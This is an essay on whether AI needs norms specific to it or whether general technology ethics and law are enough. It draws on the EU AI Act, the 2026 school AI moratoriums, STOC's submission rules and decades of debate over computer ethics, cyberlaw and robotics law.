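# When AI needs norms of its own, and when general technology ethics and law are enough

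## What makes a norm specific to AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad name for computer systems that do work people ordinarily do by judgement, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or guessing which borrower will repay. Governments, companies, universities and professional bodies have written many norms for AI, meaning standards of conduct such as moral principles, professional rules, company commitments and laws. Some people hold that AI differs enough from earlier technology to need principles and laws of its own. Others hold that the existing norms for products, professions and organisations also cover AI, since it reaches people through all three. To judge between these views, one has to know what would make a norm specific to AI.

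### The systems in question

Most current AI uses machine learning. Engineers run a program that adjusts its own settings until its outputs fit a large number of examples, rather than writing out the rule they want the computer to follow. The result is a model, a large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output.

A task-specific system makes one kind of prediction or decision, such as a credit score or a warning about a shadow on an X-ray. A general-purpose model learns from very broad data, and people can use it for many tasks its maker did not choose. For example, the large language model behind a chatbot can draft a contract, correct a program and help a child with fractions. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or sound. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser or a computer account. To book a trip, for instance,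 it searches for options, compares them, fills in the forms and pays.

Lawyers need a firmer distinction than this, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides one. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may continue to adapt after its release. For "explicit or implicit objectives", it infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual environments. The most important word is "infers". A model does this if it has learned from old files which claims look doubtful, but a spreadsheet that multiplies a person's income by a fixed rate does not, because somebody typed in the formula.

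The boundary is less clear than that contrast suggests. The legal scholar Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, reads the Act's definition of AI as covering language models, simple recommender systems and symbolic AI, which gives only the answers its programmers provided for. On that reading, the Act covers some systems that are fairly easy to understand. A norm can therefore apply to everything lawmakers call AI even when the reason for it applies to only some of those systems.

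### Occasion, text and reason

A norm can be connected to AI in three ways. People may adopt it because AI has caused them trouble. Its text may mention AI and apply to nothing else. Or its justification may depend on a feature of AI. These connections often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. The term "AI-specific norm" is best kept for a norm that applies only to AI and whose justification depends on a feature of AI, since a norm that arose because of AI, or that mentions it, may be justified by reasons unrelated to AI.

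What prompts a rule can be very different from the reason for it, as one conference's rules show. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading meeting in theoretical computer science, changed its submission rules for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee wrote that AI tools had made it much easier to generate papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee feared a surge in submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027. STOC's public list of submissions for that year has 1,665 entries.

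AI prompted the new rules, but the main ones would apply to any author. Nobody may sign more than five submissions. Authors give their names, and their papers are public from the start. For each paper, one author must record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining it. A professor who signs six papers by six students exceeds the cap even if none of them has ever used a chatbot. An author who bought a proof from a ghostwriter would have the same trouble explaining it in the video as one who got it from a model. And if submissions had doubled because universities had started paying a bonus per paper, the committee could have adopted the same cap with the same argument.

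Other STOC rules do mention AI. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and to disclose any substantive use of generative AI. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets authors use AI to prepare their slides, but an author has to give the talk. The video should show the authors' own understanding, and a hired actor reading a script would defeat that purpose as much as a synthetic voice would. The disclosure rule seems to extend an old convention, since a colleague who had contributed as much would be listed as an author or acknowledged. The human-authors rule is harder to place. The committee sets it beside the requirement that authors take full responsibility for the contents. If AI cannot bear responsibility, that is a fact about AI, but it is also true of calculators, which nobody has tried to list as authors. The committee adopted all these rules together in response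 to one problem, but whether each is specific to AI still has to be decided separately.

The school bans of September 2026 are the reverse case, since they explicitly name AI. New York City put a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI for nearly 600,000 children up to eighth grade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office announcement, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also barred companion chatbots in every grade. Later the same day, the Los Angeles school district announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices, which covers an estimated 378,000 students, as Mills Rodrigo reported in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

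The reasons given for New York's school AI rules are less specific to AI than the wording of the rules. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that children need teachers and human connection, and that they should wrestle with hard problems on their own. But pupils also avoid hard problems when they copy from an answer key or have an older sister write their essay, and a school day of recorded lessons and automatic drills would offer little human connection even without AI. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) lists further public concerns about student data, well-being, and whether the tools improve learning. Parents could raise all of these about ordinary classroom software. City officials seem to have partly recognized this, because the same package limits screens in general. It allows 30 minutes a day on individual devices in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in middle school,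 whatever the screen shows (Taitt, *No AI until high school*).

It may still make sense to single AI out, because a chatbot will write an essay on any topic within seconds for any child who asks, which no answer key or older sister can do. That reason would rest on a feature of AI, but it would need evidence that the greater ease affects learning.

Naming AI can also make a rule easier to enforce. Teachers can enforce a ban on a known kind of software more easily than a ban on anything that does a pupil's thinking. But when a familiar tool and the banned technology arrive as one product, officials have to decide which of the two they are dealing with. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and that the Los Angeles district was reviewing the announcement.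 New York and Los Angeles had already tried an even narrower rule, blocking a single product, ChatGPT, in the winter of 2022–23. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, as Mills Rodrigo recounts, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was looking into a more permissive policy.

### Neutral rules, sectoral rules and exceptions

The main alternative to naming a technology is a technology-neutral rule, which governs conduct or harm whatever technology people use. Laws against fraud, for example, apply whether a swindler writes a message by hand or has a model write it. Emissions trading is a standard example from another field, since it puts a price on carbon and lets firms choose how to cut it. A sectoral rule governs one field of activity, such as medicine or lending, and covers AI used in that field. If lenders must give refused applicants a reason, they must do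 so whether a loan officer or a scoring model made the decision. The more general a rule's wording, the more regulators and courts have to work out later what it requires of a particular system, and its requirements remain somewhat uncertain until they do.

A rule can be neutral among kinds of AI and still single out AI from everything else, as the AI Act does. Ludvigsen, to his own surprise, calls the Act's definition technology-neutral because it depends on what a system can do, whatever technique its makers used. Lawmakers can also target a narrower category than AI, for instance by identifying the models that worry them by the computing power used in training.

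The view that AI differs enough from other technologies to need norms of its own is called AI exceptionalism. In debate the word usually suggests stricter treatment, as in the school bans, but exceptional treatment can also be looser. A law that shielded AI developers from the lawsuits that makers of cars and ladders face, in order to help a young industry, would also be exceptionalism. A developer who wants that exemption has to point to something about AI that makes ordinary liability unsuitable, just as a regulator who wants a special licence has to point to something that makes ordinary licensing inadequate. People who object to one of these exceptions sometimes ask for the other without noticing that it is an exception too.

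### The comparison test

The use of AI in a practice does little to show whether the practice's moral problems are problems of AI. *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, by the philosophers Frank and Klincewicz, makes a comparison with electricity. Ventilators and artificial feeding run on electricity, and they raise some of the hardest questions in medicine: when to start, when to stop, who decides, and who gets the machine when there are too few. Electricity has almost no bearing on these questions, apart from unusual cases such as the emissions from generating the power, so an "electricity ethics" would do little to answer them.

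Their other example is software that predicts which offenders will commit further crimes. If a magic eight ball, the toy that gives a stock answer when shaken, made the predictions instead, anyone who objects to treating people as criminals because of a forecast should object just as much. That objection is therefore to predictive policing rather than to the model. A different objection, that the model reflects the prejudices in its training data, does concern the model. But Frank and Klincewicz add that this objection may also lead to the ethics of policing, because policing produced the patterns in the data.

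They think getting this right matters because attention is scarce. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments, whose signatories asked whether society should automate away all jobs. That framing makes job loss look mainly like an AI problem, when globalisation, weakly regulated capitalism and older kinds of automation also play a large part. When a problem is mislabelled, the wrong experts end up working on it. Labels also change over time. If computer scientists stopped calling some technique AI, researchers who relied on their definition would lose interest in it, even though the software would still affect the same people in the same ways.

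The comparison test turns the eight ball into a method. Take a proposed norm and state the reason for it. Then replace the AI with an ordinary program, another machine, a person or an organisation, and see whether the reason survives. If it does, the norm is not AI-specific, whatever words its authors put in the text. If it does not, some feature of AI was carrying the argument, and it should be possible to say which. (The philosopher Walter Maner had earlier proposed a similar test, based on analogies, for computers in general.)

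Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's claim for housing support. In one version a machine-learning model, trained on ten years of past decisions, has scored her claim as probably ineligible. In another, a spreadsheet has applied a formula that an official typed in. In a third, a clerk has read her file and turned her down. Three norms that somebody might propose for the model fare quite differently:

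| Proposed norm | Reason for it | If a spreadsheet decides | If a clerk decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the claimant why, and let her appeal | She needs the money and the office may be wrong | Survives | Survives |
| Try the system on sample claims before relying on it | Nobody can simply read the rule it applies | Largely falls away, since officials can read the formula | Survives in good part, since nobody can read a clerk's mind |
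| Reopen all similar refusals once one error comes to light | The same fault will recur in every similar claim | Survives | Weakens, since the next clerk may decide differently |

Much of what people find outrageous about refusal by computer belongs in the top row and has nothing to do with AI. A claimant whom a clerk turns away without a reason or an appeal has the same complaint. In the other two rows, the answer depends on what the model is compared with. Its obscurity looks special compared with a spreadsheet but ordinary compared with a clerk, while its uniformity looks special only compared with the clerk. An advocate of AI rules can therefore win the argument by choosing the spreadsheet when discussing obscurity and the clerk when discussing uniformity, and an opponent can win it by swapping them.

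One safeguard is to compare the model with whatever the office would actually use without it. Another is to try several comparators, including organisations. An agency whose thousand clerks all follow the same mistaken circular repeats an error about as consistently as any software, and the claimant may never find out who was responsible. Frank and Klincewicz mention the Ariane rocket disaster, in which programmers had reused old code and so many people contributed to the outcome that blame was hard to assign. As far as they know, no AI was involved.

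Almost any single feature of AI also appears somewhere else, given enough comparisons. The University of Oxford's *Is AI Ethics Special?* describes a research project that sensibly concludes that AI's ethical challenges may be distinctive without being unique. Genomics researchers also handle huge amounts of personal data, and large scientific collaborations already have to work out which of their many contributors is responsible for what. But AI can combine features that are usually found separately. The reasoning of the model in the benefits office is nearly as hard to inspect as the clerk's, and the model repeats itself as exactly as the spreadsheet does, while neither the clerk nor the spreadsheet has both features. Someone could argue for a separate norm for the model based on that combination, but they would have to show that the office's existing rules for clerks and software, applied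 together, leave something out.

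## What did the earlier disputes over computers, the internet and robots settle?

Philosophers began arguing in the late 1970s about whether computers raise moral problems of their own. Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s, and another about robots in the 2010s. Many current positions on AI first appeared in these disputes, and enough time has passed to see how some of them turned out.

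### Old questions with a new twist

In 1976 the philosopher Walter Maner noticed, while teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University, that cases often became more complicated when they involved a computer. Maner thought that some problems would never have existed without computers, and proposed a new field, computer ethics, to study them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Maner's colleague Deborah Johnson granted that computers gave old problems "a new twist" but denied that they created wholly new ones. The two were still disagreeing in print more than twenty years later.

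In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), a third philosopher, James Moor, explained why computers cause so much trouble. They give people new capabilities, and therefore new choices. Often no policy exists for making those choices, or the existing policies seem inadequate. Moor called this a policy vacuum. Computers create many policy vacuums because they are "logically malleable": people can shape them to do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. Nobody can list all the uses of such a machine in advance, or write policies for all of them.

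Some of the early gaps in the rules for computers look odd now. Johnson recalls in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (2001) that when companies and universities first kept data on mainframes, no law or formal policy stopped people from reading one another's files. Laws and workplace rules have since filled that gap, and Johnson now thinks of a person who does this as someone who has broken into an office.

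Ownership of software was harder to settle. Patent, copyright and trade-secret law already existed, but it was unclear what kind of thing a program was. It might be the expression of an idea, which copyright protects. It might be a process for changing the inside of a machine, which seems to fall under patents. Or it might be a series of mental steps that a person could in principle carry out, which nobody should own. Moor had called this kind of problem a conceptual muddle. In Johnson's view, the law did not already contain a correct answer. Policy makers partly made software what it is by deciding that copyright applied, and later that patents applied to some kinds of program.

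Johnson concludes that computers produce "new species of traditional moral issues". Software ownership is still a question about property, and discussing it requires no new moral theory. But Johnson also warns against carrying old policies over unchanged, because that assumes that nothing is new and that present arrangements are ideal. Many early programmers saw that everyone could have a copy of a program without its holder losing it, and a lawmaker who just applied the old property rules would have missed that possibility. The comparison test gives a mixed result here. If we replace the program with a novel, the reason for protecting its maker still applies, but the rules for novels may not suit programs.

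### Maner's search for a unique problem

In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1999), a revised version of an article from 1996, Maner tried to show that some problems belong to computing alone. An issue is unique, on Maner's definition, if it meets three conditions:

1. Computer technology has a primary and essential part in it.
2. It exploits some unique property of that technology.
3. It would not have arisen without the essential involvement of that technology. (In a weaker version, it would not have arisen in its present, highly altered form.)

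To show that the computer's part is essential, Maner argues that no satisfactory analogy exists outside computing. A satisfactory analogy must involve a machine other than a computer, and people's moral intuitions about that machine must carry over readily to computers.

Maner's opening example is a hospital computer system in Washington, DC, that broke down on 19 September 1989. The system stored the date as the number of days since 1 January 1900, in a space that could hold no number above 32,767, and on that day the count reached 32,768. The stored number became corrupt, the whole system collapsed, and the hospital had to work manually for a long time. Maner considers a car's mechanical odometer as an analogy, since it also overflows, returning to zeros after 99,999.9 kilometres, but the car keeps going. Maner would accept the analogy only if the engine, brakes and wheels stopped working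 too, because in a computer one corrupt number can bring down everything connected to it.

The example fails, I think most readers would agree, once the moral question is separated from the technical one.

Maner has shown that the failure was technically unusual, but our intuitions about other machines carry over to it easily. If a hospital ran its lights, lifts and ventilators through one main switch that would wear out after a known number of hours, the engineers should replace the switch in time, and the hospital should have a backup. Similarly, whoever chose the day counter could have worked out at installation when it would fail, and the hospital owed its patients a backup for the same reason as in the switch example. Course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, summarise the philosopher Herman Tavani's general objection that unique features of a technology do not by themselves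 produce unique ethical issues.

Another of Maner's examples is theft in amounts too small to matter to anyone. A bank's programmer takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts and makes $6,000 in a year. The scheme pays only because each transfer costs almost nothing, and Maner suggests that it is a new kind of stealing, since nobody loses anything of significant value. But a garage owner who sets a petrol pump to deliver slightly too little does much the same, and few people would hesitate to call that theft. Once the pump is set, the owner cheats every customer without further effort, and no customer loses enough to notice.

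Maner's argument about copying is stronger. A copied file matches the original bit for bit, so someone can take a program and leave its owner with everything they had before. An administrator at Brown University had reportedly called software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting or theft". Maner replies that it matters morally whether anyone loses a possession. Maner rejects photocopies as an analogy because they get worse with each generation. A printing press is a closer analogy, since a pirated novel also leaves the author's copy untouched and reads just as well. But a press does not let every reader publish at almost no cost, and that difference in scale may well call for different rules.

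Maner's standard also makes uniqueness too easy to establish, because it compares computers only with other machines. Maner argues, for instance, that computers are uniquely complex because engineers understand aeroplanes through the laws of physics but have no such laws for programs. A large government department is also hard to predict, but it does not count as a comparison because it is not a machine.

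Maner's list of properties has lasted better than the argument, because much of it is now said of AI:

| Property | Maner's example for computers | A similar claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malleable | A paralysed user can work a computer with a head-controlled pointer | One model can do many tasks its maker did not choose |
| Complex | A form for a name, address and phone number would need about 10⁶⁶ tests to cover every entry | Nobody can test a model on everything users might type |
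| Fast | Trading programs may have sped up a fall in share prices in September 1986 | AI agents can act before anyone checks them |
| Cheap | Stealing half a cent can be profitable | A model can write thousands of fraudulent messages for very little |
| Perfectly copied | Pirated software works as well as the original | Every copy of a model has the same faults |

An office computer in 1996 had all five properties. If AI needs norms of its own merely because it is fast, or because people can copy it exactly, then payroll software needs them too. Advocates of separate norms for AI have to point to something that ordinary software lacks, such as behaviour that a system learned from examples and that nobody wrote down, or show that AI has one of the five properties to a degree that changes what a sensible rule would be.

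Unique problems would make a field only if they were numerous and coherent enough to define one, and Maner admitted that after twenty years nobody had assembled a "critical mass" of them.

### Do existing principles run out?

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, sort the dispute into five positions. The "no resolution" approach treats computer cases as dilemmas without answers, so the subject has no foundation. The professional approach treats computer ethics as standards for the people who build systems, like engineering ethics. Maner, whose approach they call radical, holds that unique issues need a completely new treatment. Johnson, whose approach they call conservative, applies established theories such as utilitarianism to new versions of old problems. They call their own approach innovative.

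Floridi and Sanders find none of Maner's cases uncontroversially unique, and they would be surprised to find one that is anywhere, since significant moral issues rarely stay inside a single field. They add that a unique topic does not make a unique discipline. Abortion, for example, is a distinctive problem, but medical ethicists may need only to adapt older theories to discuss it. Floridi and Sanders also criticise the conservatives, who say that existing theory is enough, for not saying which theory they mean. They add that conservatives may miss whatever is new in a case by making it fit existing theory.

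In their own proposal, information ethics, everything that exists is an information object with some minimal moral claim, and damaging such an object is a kind of evil. This theory is one of the most ambitious to come out of computer ethics, but it covers oak trees and cathedrals as well as databases, so it is not specific to computers.

Part of the difficulty was that people meant different things by "unique". Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, distinguishes four claims:

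- **Meta-ethical:** ordinary moral categories, such as obligatory and permissible, cannot describe some acts involving computers. Himma sees little reason to believe this.
- **Normative:** existing first principles do not fully cover some computer problems, so even a perfectly intelligent observer could not resolve them from those principles alone.
- **Epistemological:** existing principles may cover the problems, but the analogies people normally use to apply them do not work.
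- **Property:** computers have morally important properties that no other non-living artefact has. Moral standing would be an example.

Himma reads Maner as making the epistemological claim, although Maner also wrote that a lack of analogies forces people to formulate new moral principles. Maner doesn't give enough support for that inference. The principle against needless harm applies directly to a hospital whose records system will fail on a predictable date, so people can see without an analogy that the hospital should prevent the failure. When people are stuck, as they were over what kind of thing a program is, the reason may only be that they don't yet understand the new thing well enough.

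None of the examples above shows that first principles fail to cover new technology, but a legislature does not have to show that before writing a rule. It can be enough that people cannot tell how a sound old principle applies to a new product and that courts keep reaching different answers. The philosophical dispute therefore counts heavily against new moral foundations for computing, but much less against new laws.

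Jason (1990), in *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics*, draws this line between ethics and law sharply. Jason imagines a faulty program that gives a cancer patient an overdose of radiation. The hospital, the computer company or the programmer might be to blame. Jason compares this to a parked car that rolls over a bystander because its badly designed emergency brake fails while the owner is away. The owner, dealer or manufacturer might be liable, but nobody concludes that cars need a branch of ethics. Jason regards both questions as purely legal, though important and tricky.

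### The law of the horse

Some lawyers also doubted that computers needed a special branch of law. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, told a conference on internet law at the University of Chicago that a former dean was proud that the law school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Easterbrook's *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) explains that the dean wanted courses only on subjects that could illuminate the entire law. Many cases involve the sale of horses, their veterinary care or people they have kicked, but a course that collected those cases would be "doomed to be shallow and to miss unifying principles". A student would learn more from the general law of contracts and injuries.

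Lawrence Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999) sums up Easterbrook's message to the specialists as "Go home". Lessig, a law professor, replied that the internet teaches something general about regulation. The design of hardware and software can direct what people do, much as a statute can. For example, a site that requires a password keeps strangers out without help from the police. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) reports that Lessig also came to think the internet revealed latent ambiguities in the law. Lessig thus accepts Easterbrook's standard and meets it. His reply is a good reason to study the internet but a weaker reason to give it separate rules, because a court that clears up an old ambiguity can do so for everyone.

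Later events did not fully vindicate either side. General law came to govern much of the internet, but lawmakers made some large exceptions. The boldest internet exceptionalists had thought of cyberspace as a separate sovereign that no existing legal system could govern. By 1999 it was clear that states could control features of internet traffic, as Balkin (2015) recalls in *The Path of Robotics Law*. Courts also tried a special test for where people could sue the owner of a website. In Zippo Manufacturing's trademark case against Zippo Dot Com, a Californian company, a federal court held that running an interactive site was enough for a lawsuit in Pennsylvania, while merely displaying information would not have been. Some courts followed this reasoning, and others struck a different balance. Congress also wrote rules for the internet alone, including Section 230, the 1996 immunity for platforms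 that carry other people's posts.

### Calo's case for robots

Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued in 2015 that robots would unsettle the law in ways the internet had not, because of three qualities. Embodiment means software can act on the physical world, and so can injure people. Emergence means a system behaves in useful ways that nobody could predict. Social valence means people respond to robots somewhat as they respond to living things. Soldiers, for example, have sometimes put themselves in danger to save military robots.

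Embodiment matters to Calo because of a compromise in American law. Courts limited liability for purely economic losses from faulty software, so hardly anyone thinks of suing when a word processor freezes and destroys a manuscript. But they allowed lawsuits when software caused physical injury. Robots run on the same kind of error-prone code, often written by many people, and can physically injure someone.

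Calo calls a technology exceptional if its widespread use requires "a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve, or if necessary replace, the law's existing balance of values. This is a moderate standard. A few new statutes do not meet it, and dozens of American states already had laws about drones, driverless cars or other robots. But the technology does not have to cause a breakdown in the rule of law.

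Calo's precedents show that an exceptional technology need not lead to a norm of its own. Radio led to its own institution, the Federal Radio Commission, in the 1920s. Railways were also exceptional in Calo's sense, but they arguably hastened the spread of a technology-neutral rule, negligence. Under that rule, people who carelessly injure others must compensate them, and it now applies to surgeons and cyclists as well.

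Calo's proposals for robots divide in the same way. He suggests that injury law might rely less on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, a change in general doctrine, and that Congress might create a Federal Robotics Commission. In 2015 the aviation regulator handled drones, the road-safety regulator handled driverless cars, and the Food and Drug Administration handled surgical robots. The United States still has no robotics commission. A commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, observes that most of Calo's examples concern gaps in liability, where a robot injures someone and nobody has to pay.

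### Balkin's objection

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, admired Calo's account but rejected the idea that a technology has "essential qualities" from which its legal problems follow. He argued that a technology's most noticeable features depend on how people use it and on the law they already have. In 1991 the internet's essence might have seemed to be cheap, anonymous messages that crossed borders. By 1999 people were worrying about filtering and surveillance. A few years later the internet's most prominent feature seemed to be its ability to let large groups organise cheaply.

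Balkin applies the same reasoning to robots. Physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges and Congress had already limited liability for other harms from digital technology. Unpredictable behaviour stands out because responsibility for it is hard to assign under existing doctrine. Lawyers would not find a feature especially interesting if the law had obvious answers about it, even if engineers did.

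The comparison test therefore also has to consider the surrounding law, which partly determines whether a feature of AI justifies a new norm. The same norm could fill a gap in one country and be redundant in another. It could also lose its justification without any change in AI, if a general rule came to cover the same harm. Still, software has stayed exactly copyable through every change in how people use computers, and a rule can reasonably rest on a property that stable. Balkin's point is that the property alone does not show that the law needs changing.

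Balkin's doubts about embodiment have held up well. Balkin declined to draw a sharp line between robots and other AI, and noted that people may see software as alive because it speaks, even if it never moves. New York's 2026 school rules bar companion chatbots, which have no bodies, and the EU's AI Act covers software as well as machines. Calo's social valence has proved important, but a system can have it without a body. Emergence has held up better than embodiment, since machine learning produces behaviour that nobody wrote out in advance.

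Calo was also cautious about the technology, and disagreed with Herbert Simon, the economist and computing pioneer. In the 1960s Simon had expected computers to do just about everything people can, in a society that would not look so different. Calo expected modest technical progress and deep legal tensions. Simon was closer on the technology, since general-purpose models now handle such varied work, but Calo was closer on the law, at least in Europe, where legislators have written a whole statute for AI. However, Calo's definition depends on whether a technology requires legal change, and the legislators' decision to change the law does not prove that AI required it.

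## Why might general ethics and general law be enough?

Many people who think existing norms are enough argue that separate norms for AI are harmful as well as unnecessary. In their view, these norms draw attention away from better rules that already exist, and sometimes release AI companies from duties that bind everyone else.

### An ethics for every technology

Sætra and Danaher (2022) argue in *To Each Technology Its Own Ethics* that older and broader branches of ethics often cover the effects of a particular technology well enough. They accept that every technology raises moral questions, but they object to founding a new field for each one. Their examples include computer ethics, AI ethics, data ethics, information ethics, robot ethics and machine ethics.

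They see three problems with dividing the ethics of technology into separate fields: the boundaries between fields are unclear, researchers repeat one another's work, and people who come to ethics through a narrow field may miss its more fundamental insights. Privacy, data collection and human obsolescence, for instance, come up in much the same form in several fields whose members hardly talk to one another. They think much of AI ethics had already been "expertly detailed by writers in philosophy and ethics of technology". They arrange the fields in a hierarchy to help developers and regulators find existing work before starting from scratch.

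Llorca Albareda and Rueda (2023), in *Divide and Rule?*, reply that Sætra and Danaher's point about blurred borders rests on an unrepresentative sample. Eight of the nine fields on Sætra and Danaher's map concern computing, and the map leaves out the ethics of nanotechnology, genetics and neuroscience, whose subjects are easy to tell apart. Neuroethicists at first argued about whether their field was new, but it has since established itself as an independent field. On this account, borders blur when people found fields whose subjects are too similar. That defends neuroethics better than it defends AI ethics, which is one of the closely related computing fields, and Llorca Albareda and Rueda admit that some of the borders between those fields are a problem.

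Llorca Albareda and Rueda respond to the complaint about duplicated work by suggesting that fields that work badly may only need more contact with neighbouring fields. They also think Sætra and Danaher assume that moral knowledge travels only from general principles down to cases, when some of it comes from practice. An ethicist who knows that deception is wrong may still have to watch a confused patient with a companion robot to find out whether the patient is deceived. Llorca Albareda and Rueda therefore favour a mixed model, in which a field applies general principles and also studies particular devices. But they concede much of the original complaint when they add that such a field should be "well purged of problems that can be dealt with at a general level". The comparison test is one way to identify and remove those problems, leaving the rest to AI ethics.

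One example of a forgotten insight supports both specialized and general ethics. Critics of nanoethics complained that its debates relied on highly speculative cases, and the same criticism applies to debates about new genetic technologies. So a small, unfashionable field produced something useful to another, but a genetics ethicist who reads only genetics ethics will never come across it.

Pareto Boada and Torras (2024), in *To each technology its own ethics?*, agree with Sætra and Danaher but think neither side of the debate found the decisive reason. They classify the ethics of technology as a "subsidiary applied ethics" and argue that such a field cannot properly be split into one ethics per technology. The term suggests that the field assists others, such as medical ethics, and has no subject matter of its own to divide.

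These arguments concern how scholars should organise their work, and a regulator could accept them all and still want a rule about AI. A more direct challenge is that many supposed problems of AI ethics are not open questions. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* gives the example of blackmail with a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording. AI makes the fake more convincing, but nobody needs a new theory to see that deceiving people in order to coerce them is wrong. The same paper describes how early portable cameras set off a panic about privacy that faded as people got used to them. The blackmail example is convincing about ethics, but it does not show whether the police can trace the blackmailer, and a new rule might help with that.

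Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, object to treating "AI" as a single category. People use the word for computing techniques, single models, finished products, data centres and machines that do not exist yet, often switching between these meanings without noticing. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that if the word picks out no unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail, and governments should repurpose existing regulation. This conclusion is too strong, because a law can cover a varied category by setting different duties within it, as traffic law does for drivers of mopeds and tanker lorries. A statute can also define its own terms, as the EU's AI Act does. The argument is still a good reason to doubt any single principle that is supposed to fit everything sold as AI.

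### Norms that developers skip

Frank and Klincewicz worry that the label "AI" sends problems to the wrong experts. In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2025) worries that the label also leads people to neglect good norms.

Mussgnug starts from Helen Nissenbaum's observation, in her work on privacy, that each social setting has norms about who may share what information with whom. A patient expects a therapist to discuss a difficult case with a supervisor, but not with an advertiser. Nissenbaum calls respect for these norms contextual integrity. When a new technology breaks one of them, that is a reason for concern, though it doesn't prove the new practice wrong, since the norm itself may be bad. But the norm probably reflects long experience, so anyone who wants to drop it should show that the new practice serves the purposes of the setting better. Mussgnug extends the idea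 from information to everything else a profession has learned, including its procedures and standards of evidence.

Mental health care is one of Mussgnug's two main cases. Companies offer chatbots that promise something like therapy, and some then share what users tell them for targeted marketing. The Mozilla Foundation called this a "data harvesting bonanza" in 2022. Psychiatrists reach a diagnosis by ruling out alternatives one at a time, and they weigh the benefit of an early diagnosis against the harm of a wrong one. A model that matches symptoms to conditions by statistical correlation does none of this. Some patients now arrive convinced of a diagnosis they got from an app or a chatbot, and want only confirmation and medication.

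The other case is measuring poverty. Development economists have learned to justify their choice of measure, check it against other evidence and state its limits. Machine-learning researchers estimate poverty cheaply from satellite images and mobile-phone records, and commonly skip these steps. Mussgnug cites studies that found such estimates can miss short-term changes in people's livelihoods and understate extreme poverty, so an agency that relied on them could send aid to the wrong places.

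Mussgnug argues that AI ethics can worsen developers' neglect of professional norms. If ethicists present AI as raising new moral questions, developers have an excuse to draft new principles instead of learning the ones that clinicians and statisticians already follow. Mussgnug recommends a "moderately conservative approach" that fits AI into established practices. The cases are good evidence that developers neglect professional norms. But a start-up in a hurry can ignore psychiatry's diagnostic manual without having read any AI principles, so it is harder to show that AI ethics is to blame.

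Some of the examples also show gaps in existing norms. Crisis Text Line, a charity, shared users' data with a for-profit company it had set up. Human volunteers answer its messages, so neither the breach of confidence nor the reason for forbidding it depends on AI. But the US medical privacy law mainly binds health providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, and many apps fall outside it. Legislators could close this gap with a technology-neutral change that extends the duty of confidentiality to anyone who offers mental health support by any means.

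Mussgnug's approach also requires a setting whose norms can apply. A depression app clearly belongs to mental health care, but a conversation with a general chatbot can move from one setting to another within a minute, as when someone asks for help with a cover letter and then mentions not having slept for a week.

### The price of an early statute

The legal version of the argument is mostly about timing. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church at first hailed the printing press as a "divine art", but later feared it as a threat to the Church's authority. Comic books, radio and video games also caused scares. AI has reached the legislative stage, with more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–24 US Congress alone.

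Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, expects most such laws to turn out badly. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop. The largest companies have the most to gain from lobbying, so they shape the rules meant to restrain them. Making a rule is so much work for agencies that they seldom revise one, and their rules become outdated. Small firms also struggle with the cost of compliance. When Mississippi required social-media platforms to check their users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Dickinson thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", with most problems left to the common law, the general rules on injuries, contracts and property that judges develop case by case.

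Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that a statute can have effects far beyond the place that passed it. California once set a flammability standard for furniture that became, in effect, a national one. Manufacturers met it by using flame retardants, whose harm to health people understood only later. Dickinson and Frazier also criticise two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, for treating the computing power used to train a model as a sign of danger. More and more models will pass any fixed threshold, so rules meant for a few extreme cases will eventually cover ordinary ones.

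Their alternative is already in use for other products. A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can sue for defamation, because liability doesn't depend on whether a human wrote the words. If a driverless vehicle hits a pedestrian, a court can ask whether the design was defective, the warnings were adequate and the operator took care. When a system is too complicated for the victim to prove what went wrong, the court can ease the burden of proof. Judges apply broad standards such as "reasonable care" to each new set of facts, and lawsuits bring out information that legislators didn't have in advance.

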